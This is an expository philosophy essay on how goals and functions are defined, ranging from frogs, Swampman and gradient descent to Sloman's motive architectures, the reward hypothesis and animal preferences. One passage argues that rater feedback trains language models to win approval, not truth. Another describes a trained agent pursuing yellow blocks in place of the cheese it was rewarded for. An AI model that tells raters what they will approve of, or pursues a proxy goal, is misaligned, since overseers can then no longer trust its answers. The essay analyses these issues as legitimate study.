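Nourishment, rather than darkness, explains why frogs evolved to snap at small dark moving things, because the snapping would have died out if those things had stopped being nourishing. This answers Jerry Fodor's objection that selection cannot determine whether the frog's goal is to catch food or to catch small dark moving things, since nearly all such things were food in the ponds where frogs evolved.

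A harder problem for the historical definition is deciding which effect counts as the goal. Snapping put food in the stomach, the food supplied energy, and the energy helped produce offspring. All of these effects help explain why frogs still snap. If producing offspring counts as the goal, every animal has the single goal of reproducing, and the distinction between fitness and an evolved proxy disappears. Neander stops at the effect that the part in question contributes most directly. This rule is sensible, but a theorist has to add it to the history.

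### Swampman

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson concluded that Swampman would have no thoughts, since it had never learned what any word means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents the case as a challenge to theories that rely on evolution, because Swampman has the right internal organisation but no history. On Millikan's theory, Swampman has no goal when he first reaches for a glass of water. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), call this kind of result "arguably bad".

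Millikan can reply that a theoretical definition doesn't have to fit every intuition. Chemists who identified water with H₂O would not call a different liquid water, even if it looked and tasted the same. But a chemist loses nothing by withholding the name, whereas a nurse looking after Swampman would have to treat him as thirsty to predict what he will do. The case shows that a goal's power to guide behaviour does not depend on its history, but history may still matter to whether a system is working properly. If Swampman came out of the swamp with a heart that did not beat, it is unclear in what sense the heart would be faulty.

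Theories that leave out history have to answer such questions from the system's present dispositions. Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that all such theories, including those of Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay, face a dilemma. One clear difficulty is that an injury which removes a disposition may also remove the standard by which the system counts as failing.

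### A desire that no ancestor had

No ancestor of anyone alive wanted to climb Mount Everest backward, so selection cannot have kept that desire for its effects. Millikan compares such a desire to a chameleon's skin pattern. On a new kind of background, a chameleon may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it exists to match skin to surroundings. Similarly, each new desire gets its function from the functions of the mechanisms people have for forming desires and acting on them. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every selected-effects theory needs such derived functions.

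Hunger strikers seem to be a problem for this account, since Millikan holds that the mechanisms should produce desires that benefit the person. She can answer that the mechanisms have two functions, forming beneficial desires and guiding action to fulfill them. A hunger striker's mechanisms may have failed at the first and still be working properly when they steer the striker away from food. It is harder to explain what makes the desire a desire for one particular outcome rather than another. The chameleon's mechanism follows a simple rule that pairs skin color with background. The rule for human desires has to cover endless new combinations of ideas, and past successes fit many different rules.

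*Rethinking Biological Functions* concludes from novel traits and inventions that a function should instead be defined as a contribution to a goal. A new trait that helps a bacterium survive seems to have a function at once, before any selection, and so does a newly invented gadget. This definition may be a good account of functions, but anyone who adopts it can no longer use functions to explain what goals are.

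### Selection within a lifetime

Learning can give a new state its own history. Suppose a finch in an aviary pecks at everything and happens to peck a lever that releases water. It then pecks the lever more often because this brings water, so Wright's formula applies within one bird's lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that defenders of the theory usually accept natural selection "or some other similar process" as a source of functions.

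Justin Garson defines a function as an activity that caused a trait to persist or reproduce better than others in a population, so a trait can have a function without reproducing. His book *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* gives the example of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which do not have offspring, though some grow stronger while others fade. Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) excludes the rocks by defining a population as individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing.

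Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows still more sources of function. He starts with outcomes that a system produces robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, which resembles the persistence and plasticity of the behavioural theories. Such an outcome is a *task function* if it has been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback or by contributing to the organism's own survival, or if a designer intended it. An internal state gets its content from the relation to the world that explains how the system achieves the outcome. This relation may be a correlation, or a shared structure like that between a map and a town.

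Swampman has no task functions when the lightning creates him, but he starts to acquire them as soon as drinking keeps him alive and he learns from his mistakes. This only partly solves the problem, because his first reach for the glass still has no goal.

### Whether training is selection

An artificial neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network is doing. In *gradient descent*, the usual method of training, a computer works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

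Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as artificial selection. Weight settings that reduce error tend to stay, as traits that increase fitness do, so their function is to reduce the loss. They accept that mutations are random whereas training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, but they think this difference doesn't matter, since both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as cumulative selection, and compares its biased variation to selective breeding. The comparison is limited because a breeder raises many puppies and breeds from a few, whereas gradient descent makes one change at a time, with no alternatives to reject.

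On Garson's definition, that absence is serious. A single network with no rivals does not belong to a population, however much it improves.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) bears directly on this objection. It analyses a single network that undergoes random mutations. Take one weight, and suppose that each mutation shifts it by a small random amount with mean 0 and variance σ². A shift that lowers the loss always stays. A shift that raises the loss by ΔU stays with probability e^(−βΔU), which is about 1 − βΔU when ΔU is small. Uphill shifts therefore survive slightly less often than downhill ones, and the average works out as

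average shift = −(βσ²/2) × slope of the loss

This is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, so blind mutation with a test after each trial follows, on average, the same path as gradient descent.

The result makes it hard to see why whether a network has a goal should depend on real rivals. It would be odd if a network had a goal when the computer tried out small changes one by one, but not when the computer calculated which changes would help. Still, the result does not refute Garson, because functions depend on what caused a change, and two different causes can produce the same series of changes. Each mutant also briefly competes with its parent, whereas gradient descent never creates a mutant.

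Another possible population lies inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random initial weights as the variation on which gradient descent acts, amplifying useful patterns and diminishing others. A small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, gives some support to this idea. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how it first memorised its training examples and did poorly on new ones, then learned a general method, after which the memorising parts disappeared. One mechanism had displaced another that did the same job, much as Garson's definition requires. Training in that experiment also penalised large weights, which discouraged keeping both mechanisms, so the competition may be weaker elsewhere.

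*Reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more probable, fits the definition better. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of one action lowers the total probability of the others. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues on separate grounds that this kind of training produces agents and that *supervised learning*, which trains a system on correct answers, does not. Only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's later consequences. A program that learned to label photographs may have the function of labelling them correctly without having any goal that its labels serve.

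These points favour counting training as selection in Wright's sense, because networks have their weights as a result of what those weights did. Whether training also meets Garson's stricter condition depends on the method and on how much the parts of a network compete.

### Trained for one thing, pursuing another

If training does confer functions, the frog's problem arises again for language models, which learn to produce text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next word, from ultimate functions such as describing the world accurately. They imagine judges who pick the more truthful of two answers, and training that then makes such answers more probable. They argue that the internal states that survive this training do so because they track the facts.

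Two papers from 2026 dispute this. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that such training directs a model's representations towards human beliefs, and Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the model gets its connection to the world from the people who rate it. The comparison with the frog favours the critics here. A pellet does not nourish a frog that mistakes it for a fly, but a false answer that convinces the raters earns the model the same reinforcement as a true one. The model's internal states therefore survive because the raters approve of its answers, and the truth of those answers contributes only as far as the raters can recognise it.

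"What it was trained for" can therefore mean what the designers intended (truth, in this case) or what training reinforced (approval). Shea's theory allows the first meaning, because it can count the designers' intention as a source of functions, while Millikan's definition, applied to training, favours the second.

A goal defined by history need not match what the system now pursues. Suppose engineers reward a simulated mouse for reaching cheese, which is always yellow in training, and then fix its weights. In a new maze, the mouse runs past white cheese to a yellow block. On a behavioural theory, its goal is yellow things. On Millikan's theory, its goal is cheese and it has made a mistake, since reaching cheese is what kept the routine in place. Under Neander's rule, the goal could be yellow things, as the outcome to which the routine contributes most directly. If the engineers resume training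 and reward the mouse for reaching blocks, then on Garson's and Shea's accounts blocks can eventually become its goal.

The behavioural answer is the one to use for predicting the mouse, because the mouse will keep running to yellow blocks whatever it was rewarded for. The historical answer explains why the mouse has this routine and in what sense the routine is failing. Someone who knows only that a system's historical goal is cheese cannot be sure where it will go next. Even the choice between "cheese" and "yellow things" may be too narrow. In a later post on the Brains blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a system with such an unusual training history may track features of the world for which people have no concept.

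## Motives that no reward explains

A mouse that runs to a yellow block may have a specification in its brain such as "get next to something yellow". Suppose this specification determines which plans the mouse makes and ends the search when a plan succeeds. According to a third kind of theory, the specification is then a motive because of how it works inside the mouse, whether natural selection, training or a bolt of lightning put it there. On this theory, Swampman is thirsty as soon as he exists, because the state that makes him go to the glass of water functions in him as it did in Davidson.

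Sloman's version of the theory adds the claim that an agent can have motives just because of its *architecture*, the arrangement of its mechanisms, with no prospect of reward. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he rejected the assumption, held by many people in psychology and AI, that an agent takes up a new aim only because it expects some benefit or has had one before.

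### A crow and a pebble

Sloman's minimal design has three mechanisms. The first stores beliefs about recent events. The second copies some of these beliefs into a separate store of desires. The third selects a desire and passes it to a planner, which works out how to bring about what the desire specifies.

Suppose that a young crow with this design is standing beside a puddle when a pebble rolls off a wall and falls in with a splash. One cycle then runs as follows:

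1. The first mechanism records that a pebble fell into the puddle. Its store also holds the beliefs that a dog barked and that a branch moved in the wind.
2. The second mechanism copies the belief about the pebble into the store of desires. It needs no reason to copy this belief rather than another, and could choose at random.
3. The third mechanism picks the new desire, and the planner finds a way to satisfy it: walk to another pebble, pick it up, carry it to the puddle and let go.
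4. The crow carries out the plan, and the first mechanism records a second splash. If the design also compares the two stores, the match can cancel the desire.

The copying step turns descriptive information into control information without changing its content. In the second store, "a pebble falls into the puddle" specifies something for the crow to bring about.

The crow never predicts that it will enjoy the splash or gain anything from it, and no number in the design represents the value of a splash. Calling the splash itself the reward doesn't explain why the crow has this motive if "reward" means whatever an agent is trying to bring about, because every motive then has a reward.

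### Why evolution might build such a crow

A fixed reflex ties one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement, as when a puff of air makes an eye blink. Sloman's second mechanism is also a kind of reflex, but it produces a desire instead of a movement. The planner then fits the crow's movements to where the pebbles and puddles are, and the crow can postpone acting on the desire if a fox appears.

A young crow that drops pebbles into puddles finds out what heavy things do in water. Years later, in a drought, it might use this knowledge to raise the water in a narrow hole until it can drink. The young crow couldn't predict that benefit, because it would have to know what it was going to learn, how likely a drought was, and how often holes and loose stones occur together. No crow has to know this for selection to work. If crows that copied events into desires left more descendants on average,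 the copying mechanism would spread. Learning about the world would then be the mechanism's selected effect, but on Sloman's account the crow's desire would be a motive even without that history.

Copying at random would also be dangerous, since the crow might see a falcon strike and want to see it again. Selection would probably favour crows that copied only certain kinds of event. Such selective copying resembles a crude estimate of benefit, but no individual crow makes that estimate or can revise it when circumstances change.

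*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an experiment by Chu and Schulz with four- and five-year-olds in a room where some pencils were fixed to the wall within easy reach and others required a jump. Most children who were told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children invited to play a game often went for the harder ones. Gershman calls the efficient pursuit of goals an agent has chosen for itself *conditional rationality*. This fits Sloman's design, in which the planner is sensible but the desires it receives need not be.

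Gershman explains such choices differently, by an expected gain. In his theory an agent picks goals that promise to go better than it currently predicts. For a goal *g* pursued from situation *s*, the attraction is

U = V − V̂

where V is the total reward that the agent's policy would really bring and V̂ is the agent's present estimate of it. Once the agent has learned how to reach the goal, the two are equal and the attraction is zero. A crow of this kind would stop dropping pebbles when splashes no longer surprised it, while Sloman's minimal crow would carry on for as long as pebbles fell in front of it. Children do tire of games, which favours Gershman's theory of play over the bare three-mechanism design. But a copying mechanism that skipped familiar events would tire of them too, without estimating anything. Sloman's argument establishes that motives without expected reward are possible.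 Whether crows or children have them is a matter for experiment.

### Many motives and little attention

The minimal crow deals with one desire at a time. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) asked what else an agent needs if it has many independent sources of motives, can think about only a few motives at once, and lives in a world that keeps changing while it thinks. They held that people are like this, and that a person's desires do not all derive from a single top-level goal.

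In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat a motive's content as a description, so an agent can combine it with others before it plans. They illustrate the advantage with a rat that has one good route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may go straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones, whereas it gets all three if it combines the two goals before planning.

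A motive also has several attributes that affect what happens to it. Its *importance* is how much it matters, for its own sake or as a means to something else. A goal that serves a very important end can still matter little if there are other ways to reach that end. Its *urgency* depends on how costs and benefits change with time. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes before it is too late. For a student who loses five points for each day an essay is late, the cost of delay grows gradually. Urgency can also fall and rise again with the seasons, as it does for planting seeds.

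The third attribute, *insistence*, is the motive's power to get attention. A fast mechanism estimates insistence from rough signs of importance and urgency, since a careful assessment would use up the attention the mechanism is meant to protect. A filter then blocks motives whose insistence is below a threshold, which rises when the agent is busy with something important. Because the estimate is quick, the filter sometimes makes mistakes.

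Beaudoin and Sloman worked this out for a robot nursemaid, an immobile machine in charge of robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches around the nursery, run out of battery, fall ill, or start hitting each other when an area is crowded. Simpler robots called nannies carry the babies about and send signals to the nursemaid. Each signal describes a problem and has an intensity, which is the basis for insistence. For example, the intensity rises as a baby gets closer to a ditch.

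In the sample scenario, the nursemaid starts with two problems: one area holds more than three babies, and a baby elsewhere has a low battery. It first deals with the crowding by ordering a nanny to move a baby. It has just turned to the battery when its monitoring reveals that an old baby is missing. The baby's age makes this signal intense enough to interrupt the nursemaid's work on the battery. The nursemaid asks every nanny to report what it can see, plans a search in case the baby does not turn up, and goes back to the battery problem. It sends the baby with the low battery to the recharge point and has another baby moved out of that area to prevent crowding there. Meanwhile, a third baby's battery has run low, and the nursemaid pays no attention to it. When there is still no news of the missing baby, the nursemaid sends a nanny to the only section it has not checked.

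The nursemaid neglects that battery because its attention is limited, not necessarily because it considers the baby unimportant. Beaudoin wrote this scenario as a specification while he was still building the program, so it gives no evidence that the design copes well. It does show why insistence has to be distinct from importance. Beaudoin's later essay *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* also distinguishes insistence from *intensity*, a motive's tendency to produce action. The nurse who gave the wrong dose can have a wish to keep quiet that she considers unimportant, that keeps coming back to mind, and that never moves her to act. In these terms, the wish has high insistence and low intensity. Theories based on behaviour had trouble accounting for it.

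Beaudoin and Sloman also denied that all motives can be measured on one scale. A committee member who will not tolerate unfair discrimination opposes a proposal as soon as he recognises it as discriminatory. An observer could give his rule an infinite weight, but the member does not need that number to decide. A person may also be able to rank some options by how good they are for health, and others by how good they are for friendships, without a common measure of the two. Beaudoin and Sloman argued that a common scale would make people's rankings transitive, and that real rankings are not. If rankings were transitive, anyone who ranked A above B and B above C would rank A above C. This argument is weaker, because a person with a single scale would also choose inconsistently if she applied it carelessly or if it changed with her mood.

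### The reward hypothesis

The main objection to Sloman is that any agent of this kind also maximises some reward. We could give the crow a reward of 1 for doing what its three mechanisms would make it do next, and 0 for doing anything else. If the description of each situation includes the contents of the crow's two stores and the outcome of any random choice, the crow earns the highest possible total. Gershman similarly concedes that one can rewrite his own agents, which choose their goals at one level and pursue them at another, as agents facing an ordinary reward problem with a larger set of states.

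The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed something more ambitious, the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They represented a goal as a set of preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries over histories. The preferences have to meet five conditions:

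- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers a drink to a seed also prefers a coin toss between a drink and a nap to a coin toss between a seed and a nap.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
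- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility function *u*. They already allow a kind of reward, because each step's reward can be the change in utility it brings. If the utility of the history so far goes from 0 to 3, then to 2, then to 7, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. But computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

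The fifth condition removes the need for memory. It gives a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest experience:

u(step followed by h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference has this form if and only if it meets all five conditions.

Some simple tasks fail the test. In one, a robot walks back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. It must press red in one room and blue in the other, in either order. A Markov reward can depend only on the room and the colour pressed there. Red earns *a* in the first room and *c* in the second, and blue earns *b* and *d*. On each round trip, the two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, and the two unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

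A case in Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, has this structure. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly all the environments, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the proofs in the 2021 paper give counterexamples but no general rule for which tasks a Markov reward cannot express.

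These results don't answer the objection to Sloman, because the limits they establish apply only to rewards that depend on a fixed description of the situation, and the objector can always add to that description. If the robot remembers which button it pressed last, and the memory counts as part of its situation, it can be rewarded for switching.

### The evolutionary critique

Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things break the conditions in two places. They say Completeness fails because evolution produces species that cannot be ranked against each other, such as grass and grasshoppers. That is true of species, but it does not affect whether one grasshopper can rank its own options. Completeness is a condition on preferences, and evolution has no preferences, or even purposes, as Hamidi and Deacon themselves accept. Beaudoin and Sloman's case of health and friendship is a better challenge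 to Completeness because both motives belong to one person.

Their second argument concerns the needs of a single animal. They grant that the reward hypothesis can handle several drives, since a formula can combine them into one number. But many drives set limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finch wants as many seeds as possible while keeping its average risk of death at or below 1%. Feeding under a bush brings 4 seeds at a risk of 1%, and feeding in the open brings 10 seeds at 2%. The finch prefers the bush, because feeding in the open breaks the limit. Now let a coin decide whether it feeds at all or stays on its branch without risk. The bush then brings 2 seeds on average at 0.5%, and the open ground 5 seeds at 1%, so the finch prefers the open ground. This reversal violates Independence. The finch's best plan is to feed in the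 open half the time, at random, whereas an agent that maximises a single reward never needs to randomise.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a limit on *average* risk. A finch that treats death as a very large loss, like the earlier finch that valued a hawk's strike at −100, satisfies Independence. A finch that refused any risk of death for any number of seeds would violate Continuity, but real finches accept some risk when they drink where falcons hunt. Experiments would have to establish whether any animal keeps its average risk within a limit.

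Hamidi and Deacon also ask where a reward function comes from. A robot gets its reward from an engineer, and a curiosity reward only replaces one designed objective with another. They conclude that such a robot can hardly be said to have agency of its own, because they trace agency to chemical systems that keep themselves going. They disagree directly with Sloman on this point. A robot built like the crow would have a motive in his sense, because it would form and pursue the desire for a splash in the same way as the bird. Hamidi and Deacon can accept that and still hold that nothing is at stake for the robot.

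### What redescription shows about the mechanism

The reward of 1 for doing whatever the three mechanisms produce fits the crow's behaviour perfectly, but only because its inventor first worked out what the mechanisms would do. The reward adds no predictions to those we can already make from the mechanisms. It would also fit a crow that behaved the same way but had quite different internal mechanisms.

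Even a serious reward function does not specify the mechanism that produces behaviour. Abel and Ho treat rewards as a notation and preferences as what the notation means, so two different reward functions can express the same goal. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours may reward herself for each improvement in her training times. If she also penalises herself equally for each setback, these added incentives do not change the best way to train. Without the penalty, she would do best to get slower now and then so that she could improve again.

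Interfering with an agent can reveal differences that its normal behaviour hides. Two crows might drop pebbles equally often, one because it copies recent events into desires and the other because it estimates how much it will learn. A drug that disabled the estimates would stop only the second crow. Limited time and memory also matter. Gershman notes that settling on a goal first makes planning easier, because the agent can then ignore much of its situation, but can leave the agent stuck with a bad goal. People do persist with goals in this way. A reward function for the equivalent one-level problem specifies what would be best, so it gives no reason to expect that mistake.

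Bowling and colleagues distinguish expressing a goal from the behaviour of whoever pursues it. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and argues that engineers should drop the reward function from planning, because a single number does not show what a plan is for.

Still, a reward function can be evidence about a mechanism. If a short reward function, written in advance, predicted what crows did in new situations, that would be a good reason to look for something in the crow's brain that tracked the same quantity. In brains generally, the usual candidate is dopamine. Hamidi and Deacon cite recordings in which individual dopamine neurons carried different error signals for different features of a situation, whereas a simple reward theory would predict one shared signal. Other cells might combine these signals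 later, so the recordings count against the simplest version of the theory but not every version.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise three objections to looking inside an agent for its goals. Two systems can be directed towards cheese by radically different means, a single system may contain several such means, and part of a goal may lie in the agent's surroundings. Sloman can accept the first two, because he identifies a motive by the job it does, and different parts can do the same job. The third is harder for him, because it brings back the question of whether the mouse was after cheese or something yellow. If only pebbles ever fall into the crow's puddle, the test that cancels its desire may respond to just the sound of a splash. To say that the desire is still for a pebble, we must then appeal to the crow's surroundings or history.

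## Why some animals have preferences and not only reflexes

The crow that wants another splash has a motive, but it does not have to rank the splash against anything else. A preference represents one option as worth more than another, and behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether an animal has one. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they meet, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but a slug that is laying leaves its own eggs alone, as if it valued them above a meal. *The Descent of Preferences*, by the philosopher David Spurrett (2018), gives a simpler explanation. The slug releases a hormone during laying that inhibits eating, so it spares its eggs without representing them as worth anything.

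Many economists are not concerned with this difference. When they say that a shopper prefers tea to coffee, they mean only that her purchases fit that ranking. A ranking can also fit the slug's behavior, but we learn as little about the slug's mechanism from it as we learn about the crow's from a made-up reward.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) reports that the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson distinguished three ideas of utility in 2024. *Representational* utility merely describes choices. *Substantive* utility is measurable brain activity that both matches choices and drives them. *Hedonic* utility is substantive utility that the animal also feels as pleasure. Each adds a claim to the one before, so each needs more evidence.

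Robson and Robalino base their case for substantive utility on an experiment by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz with two monkeys. The experimenters offered gambles with even odds of a smaller or a larger amount of juice, and found the certain amount that each monkey liked as much as each gamble. From many such matches they drew each monkey's utility curve, which correctly predicted its choices in new gambles. When they then gave the monkeys unexpected amounts of juice, bursts of activity in dopamine neurons rose with the amount in much the same way as the curve. This is good evidence that the brain contains a signal of subjective value, but weaker evidence that the signal drives choice. The neurons might respond to a value that other cells compute, and researchers still disagree about whether dopamine mainly produces wanting or mainly supports learning.

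The case for hedonic utility is even weaker. Neuroscientists link pleasure to the brain's opioid receptors, but in one experiment people's brains released opioids after both palatable and unpalatable meals.

### The case for a common scale

Spurrett's preferences are substantive but need not be hedonic. They are states that rank the actions open to an animal, given its needs and surroundings, and the animal need not be conscious of them or reason with them. His argument for why selection would favour them runs as follows:

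1. Actions have many kinds of cost and return. A trip to a pool brings water, and it costs energy, time, exposure to predators and whatever else the animal could have done instead.
2. The worth of the same return changes as the animal's needs change.
3. An animal cannot do everything at once, because different actions use the same parts of its body.
4. An animal that picks the better action more often therefore has an advantage.
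5. States that put a value on each available action, in a currency common to all the costs and returns, would help it do so.
6. Selection will favour such states where they bring in more than they cost, and where small changes to existing animals can produce them.

An animal could in principle be an exception to the third premise. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett imagines a creature built like a Swiss Army knife, with a separate appendage for each task, such as drinking or scratching its head. It would be enormous, and most of its parts would be idle. Real animals use the same limbs for different tasks, so a dog has to stop walking to scratch. The physiologist Charles Sherrington called the last point at which the nervous system can switch between two such movements their *final common path*. A comparison of values could take place there. In monkeys, Michael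 Platt and Paul Glimcher found that cells involved in producing an eye movement were more active when the animal expected a larger return from looking that way.

The fifth premise requires a currency more abstract than calories or water, because no single resource is always the scarce one. Calories may limit an animal in one season and water in another. Well-off people buying groceries are often limited more by time than by money.

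Spurrett claims only that a common scale would help. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover made the stronger claim that orderly choice between different kinds of goods is impossible without one. Their rats traded off sugar solution against electrical brain stimulation, and still chose flexibly when one option combined the two. The experiment makes a common scale plausible for those rats, but it cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same choices.

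The machinery for preferences can be simple. Some reinforcement-learning programs find good policies without any model of how the world works, just by correcting their estimates when the actual reward differs from the predicted one. Spurrett concludes that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. He also admits that programmers often do the hard part for these systems by describing the situation to them. A chess program of this kind is given the type and position of every piece, whereas an animal has to recognise its situation before it can rank its options.

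### Sterelny's simpler animal

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that most animals can manage without preferences. He described a simple form of control, the *detection system*, in which one cue triggers one response. A cockroach has hair cells that react to gusts of air and set it running, and this response is useful because enough of those gusts come from predators. Detection systems work badly when other organisms produce misleading cues. A reed warbler that accepted anything resembling its own eggs would raise cuckoos, so it does better to combine cues, such as whether it has laid yet this season and whether it has just seen a cuckoo.

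Sterelny thinks that signals from inside the body differ from external ones. He expects an animal's internal signals of need to be reliable, because the parts of its body share its interests and do not benefit from deceiving one another. A fixed order of priority among drives can then determine what the animal does.

Spurrett replies that internal signals are often ambiguous even when they are honest. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors that normally detect digestible sugar. Salt receptors respond differently depending on how much sodium the body already contains, so the same signal can correspond to different amounts of salt in the food. The body also has no single temperature sensor. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on a person's nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine these signals before it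 can motivate someone to move towards a fire. Interests within a body can also conflict, since parasites live there and even the genes of one individual can have opposing interests.

These examples show that working out a single need can be hard, but not that an animal must compare its needs on one scale. A brain could combine many cues into an excellent thirst signal and still rank its drives in a fixed order. Spurrett's argument about trade-offs is better. An animal that always puts safety before water will give up any amount of water for the slightest gain in safety. A fixed order also does not help an animal choose between actions that serve the same drive, as herring gulls do when they choose which eggs to brood by size, shape, colour and position.

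Sterelny's and Spurrett's positions are closer than they seem, because Sterelny's drives might vary in strength. Spurrett accepts that drives that vary in this way would do much of what he wants preferences to do.

### Three needs and four actions

An example with invented numbers shows how much the remaining difference matters. A small bird needs water, food and safety, and has four options for the next hour.

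| Action | Water gained | Food gained | Exposure to hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink at the pool | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Eat seeds on the ground | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Eat berries in a bush | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stay on the branch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The common scale weights each effect by the bird's present state:

worth = thirst × water + hunger × food − danger × exposure

| Situation | Thirst, hunger, danger | Pool | Seeds | Berries | Branch |
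|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hawk in sight | 1, 4, 1 | 3 | 22 | 14 | 0 |
| Hawk far away | 4, 3, 3 | 15 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Hawk close by | 4, 3, 25 | −51 | −32 | −4 | 0 |

A bird with a fixed order of drives stays on the branch if it can see any hawk. Otherwise, it drinks if it is at all thirsty, and eats only when it is not thirsty. In the first situation, it is very hungry and barely thirsty, so it goes to the pool and gets 3, while a bird that uses the common scale gets 22. In the second, it sits still for the whole hour because of a distant hawk and gets 0, while the other bird gets 18. Both get 0 in the third.

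A bird whose drives vary in strength acts on the strongest one and does whatever serves that drive best. It eats seeds in the first situation, drinks in the second and stays put in the third, scoring 22, 15 and 0 points. It loses only 3 points, by not eating the berries in the second situation. They are the best option there, although they are not the best source of either water or food.

The common scale has drawbacks. The bird has to estimate how each action will affect each need, combine the estimates and compare the totals, perhaps while a hawk is diving at it. An error in one signal can also distort the whole ranking. If the bird's thirst in the second situation registers as 6 when it is really 4, the pool appears to be worth 27 and the berries 24, so the bird flies to the pool and loses 3 points. Suppose the three situations are equally common and the extra machinery takes 2 points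 off each choice. The scale still easily beats the fixed order, because its choices score about 12 points more on average before the deduction. But they score only 1 point more than choices made by following the strongest drive, so after the deduction the scale does worse than that rule.

The example suggests that Spurrett is right about rigid hierarchies and that Sterelny may be right about many real animals. Full preferences are useful where compromises like the berries are common. But even the bird with variable drives needs part of a common scale, because it has to compare the strength of its thirst with that of its fear.

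### What an animal will give up

Experimenters measure how much an animal values different goods by finding the rate at which it will trade one for another. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts while recording single neurons in the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region just above the eyes. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes a session of this kind in which the monkey treated one drop of its favourite juice as equal to 4.1 drops of the other. Its choices were not perfectly consistent, since it sometimes took three drops of the other juice over one drop of its favourite.

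*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews recordings from neurons in monkeys choosing between juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one particular juice on offer, some the value of the chosen juice, and some only which juice the monkey chose. Their activity did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. The neurons therefore tracked the juice's value, not the tendency to make a particular movement that reflexes would predict. A neuron for the value of apple juice responded the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water, and choices based on values that do not depend on the alternative are bound to be transitive.

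The goods can be very different. Karli Watson and Platt found that male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and neurons in the same region tracked the value of the combined offer. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, offered monkeys pairs of rewards. As the animals consumed the rewards, they tired of some faster than others, and the neural signals changed along with their choices. Spurrett's second premise requires this sensitivity to changing needs.

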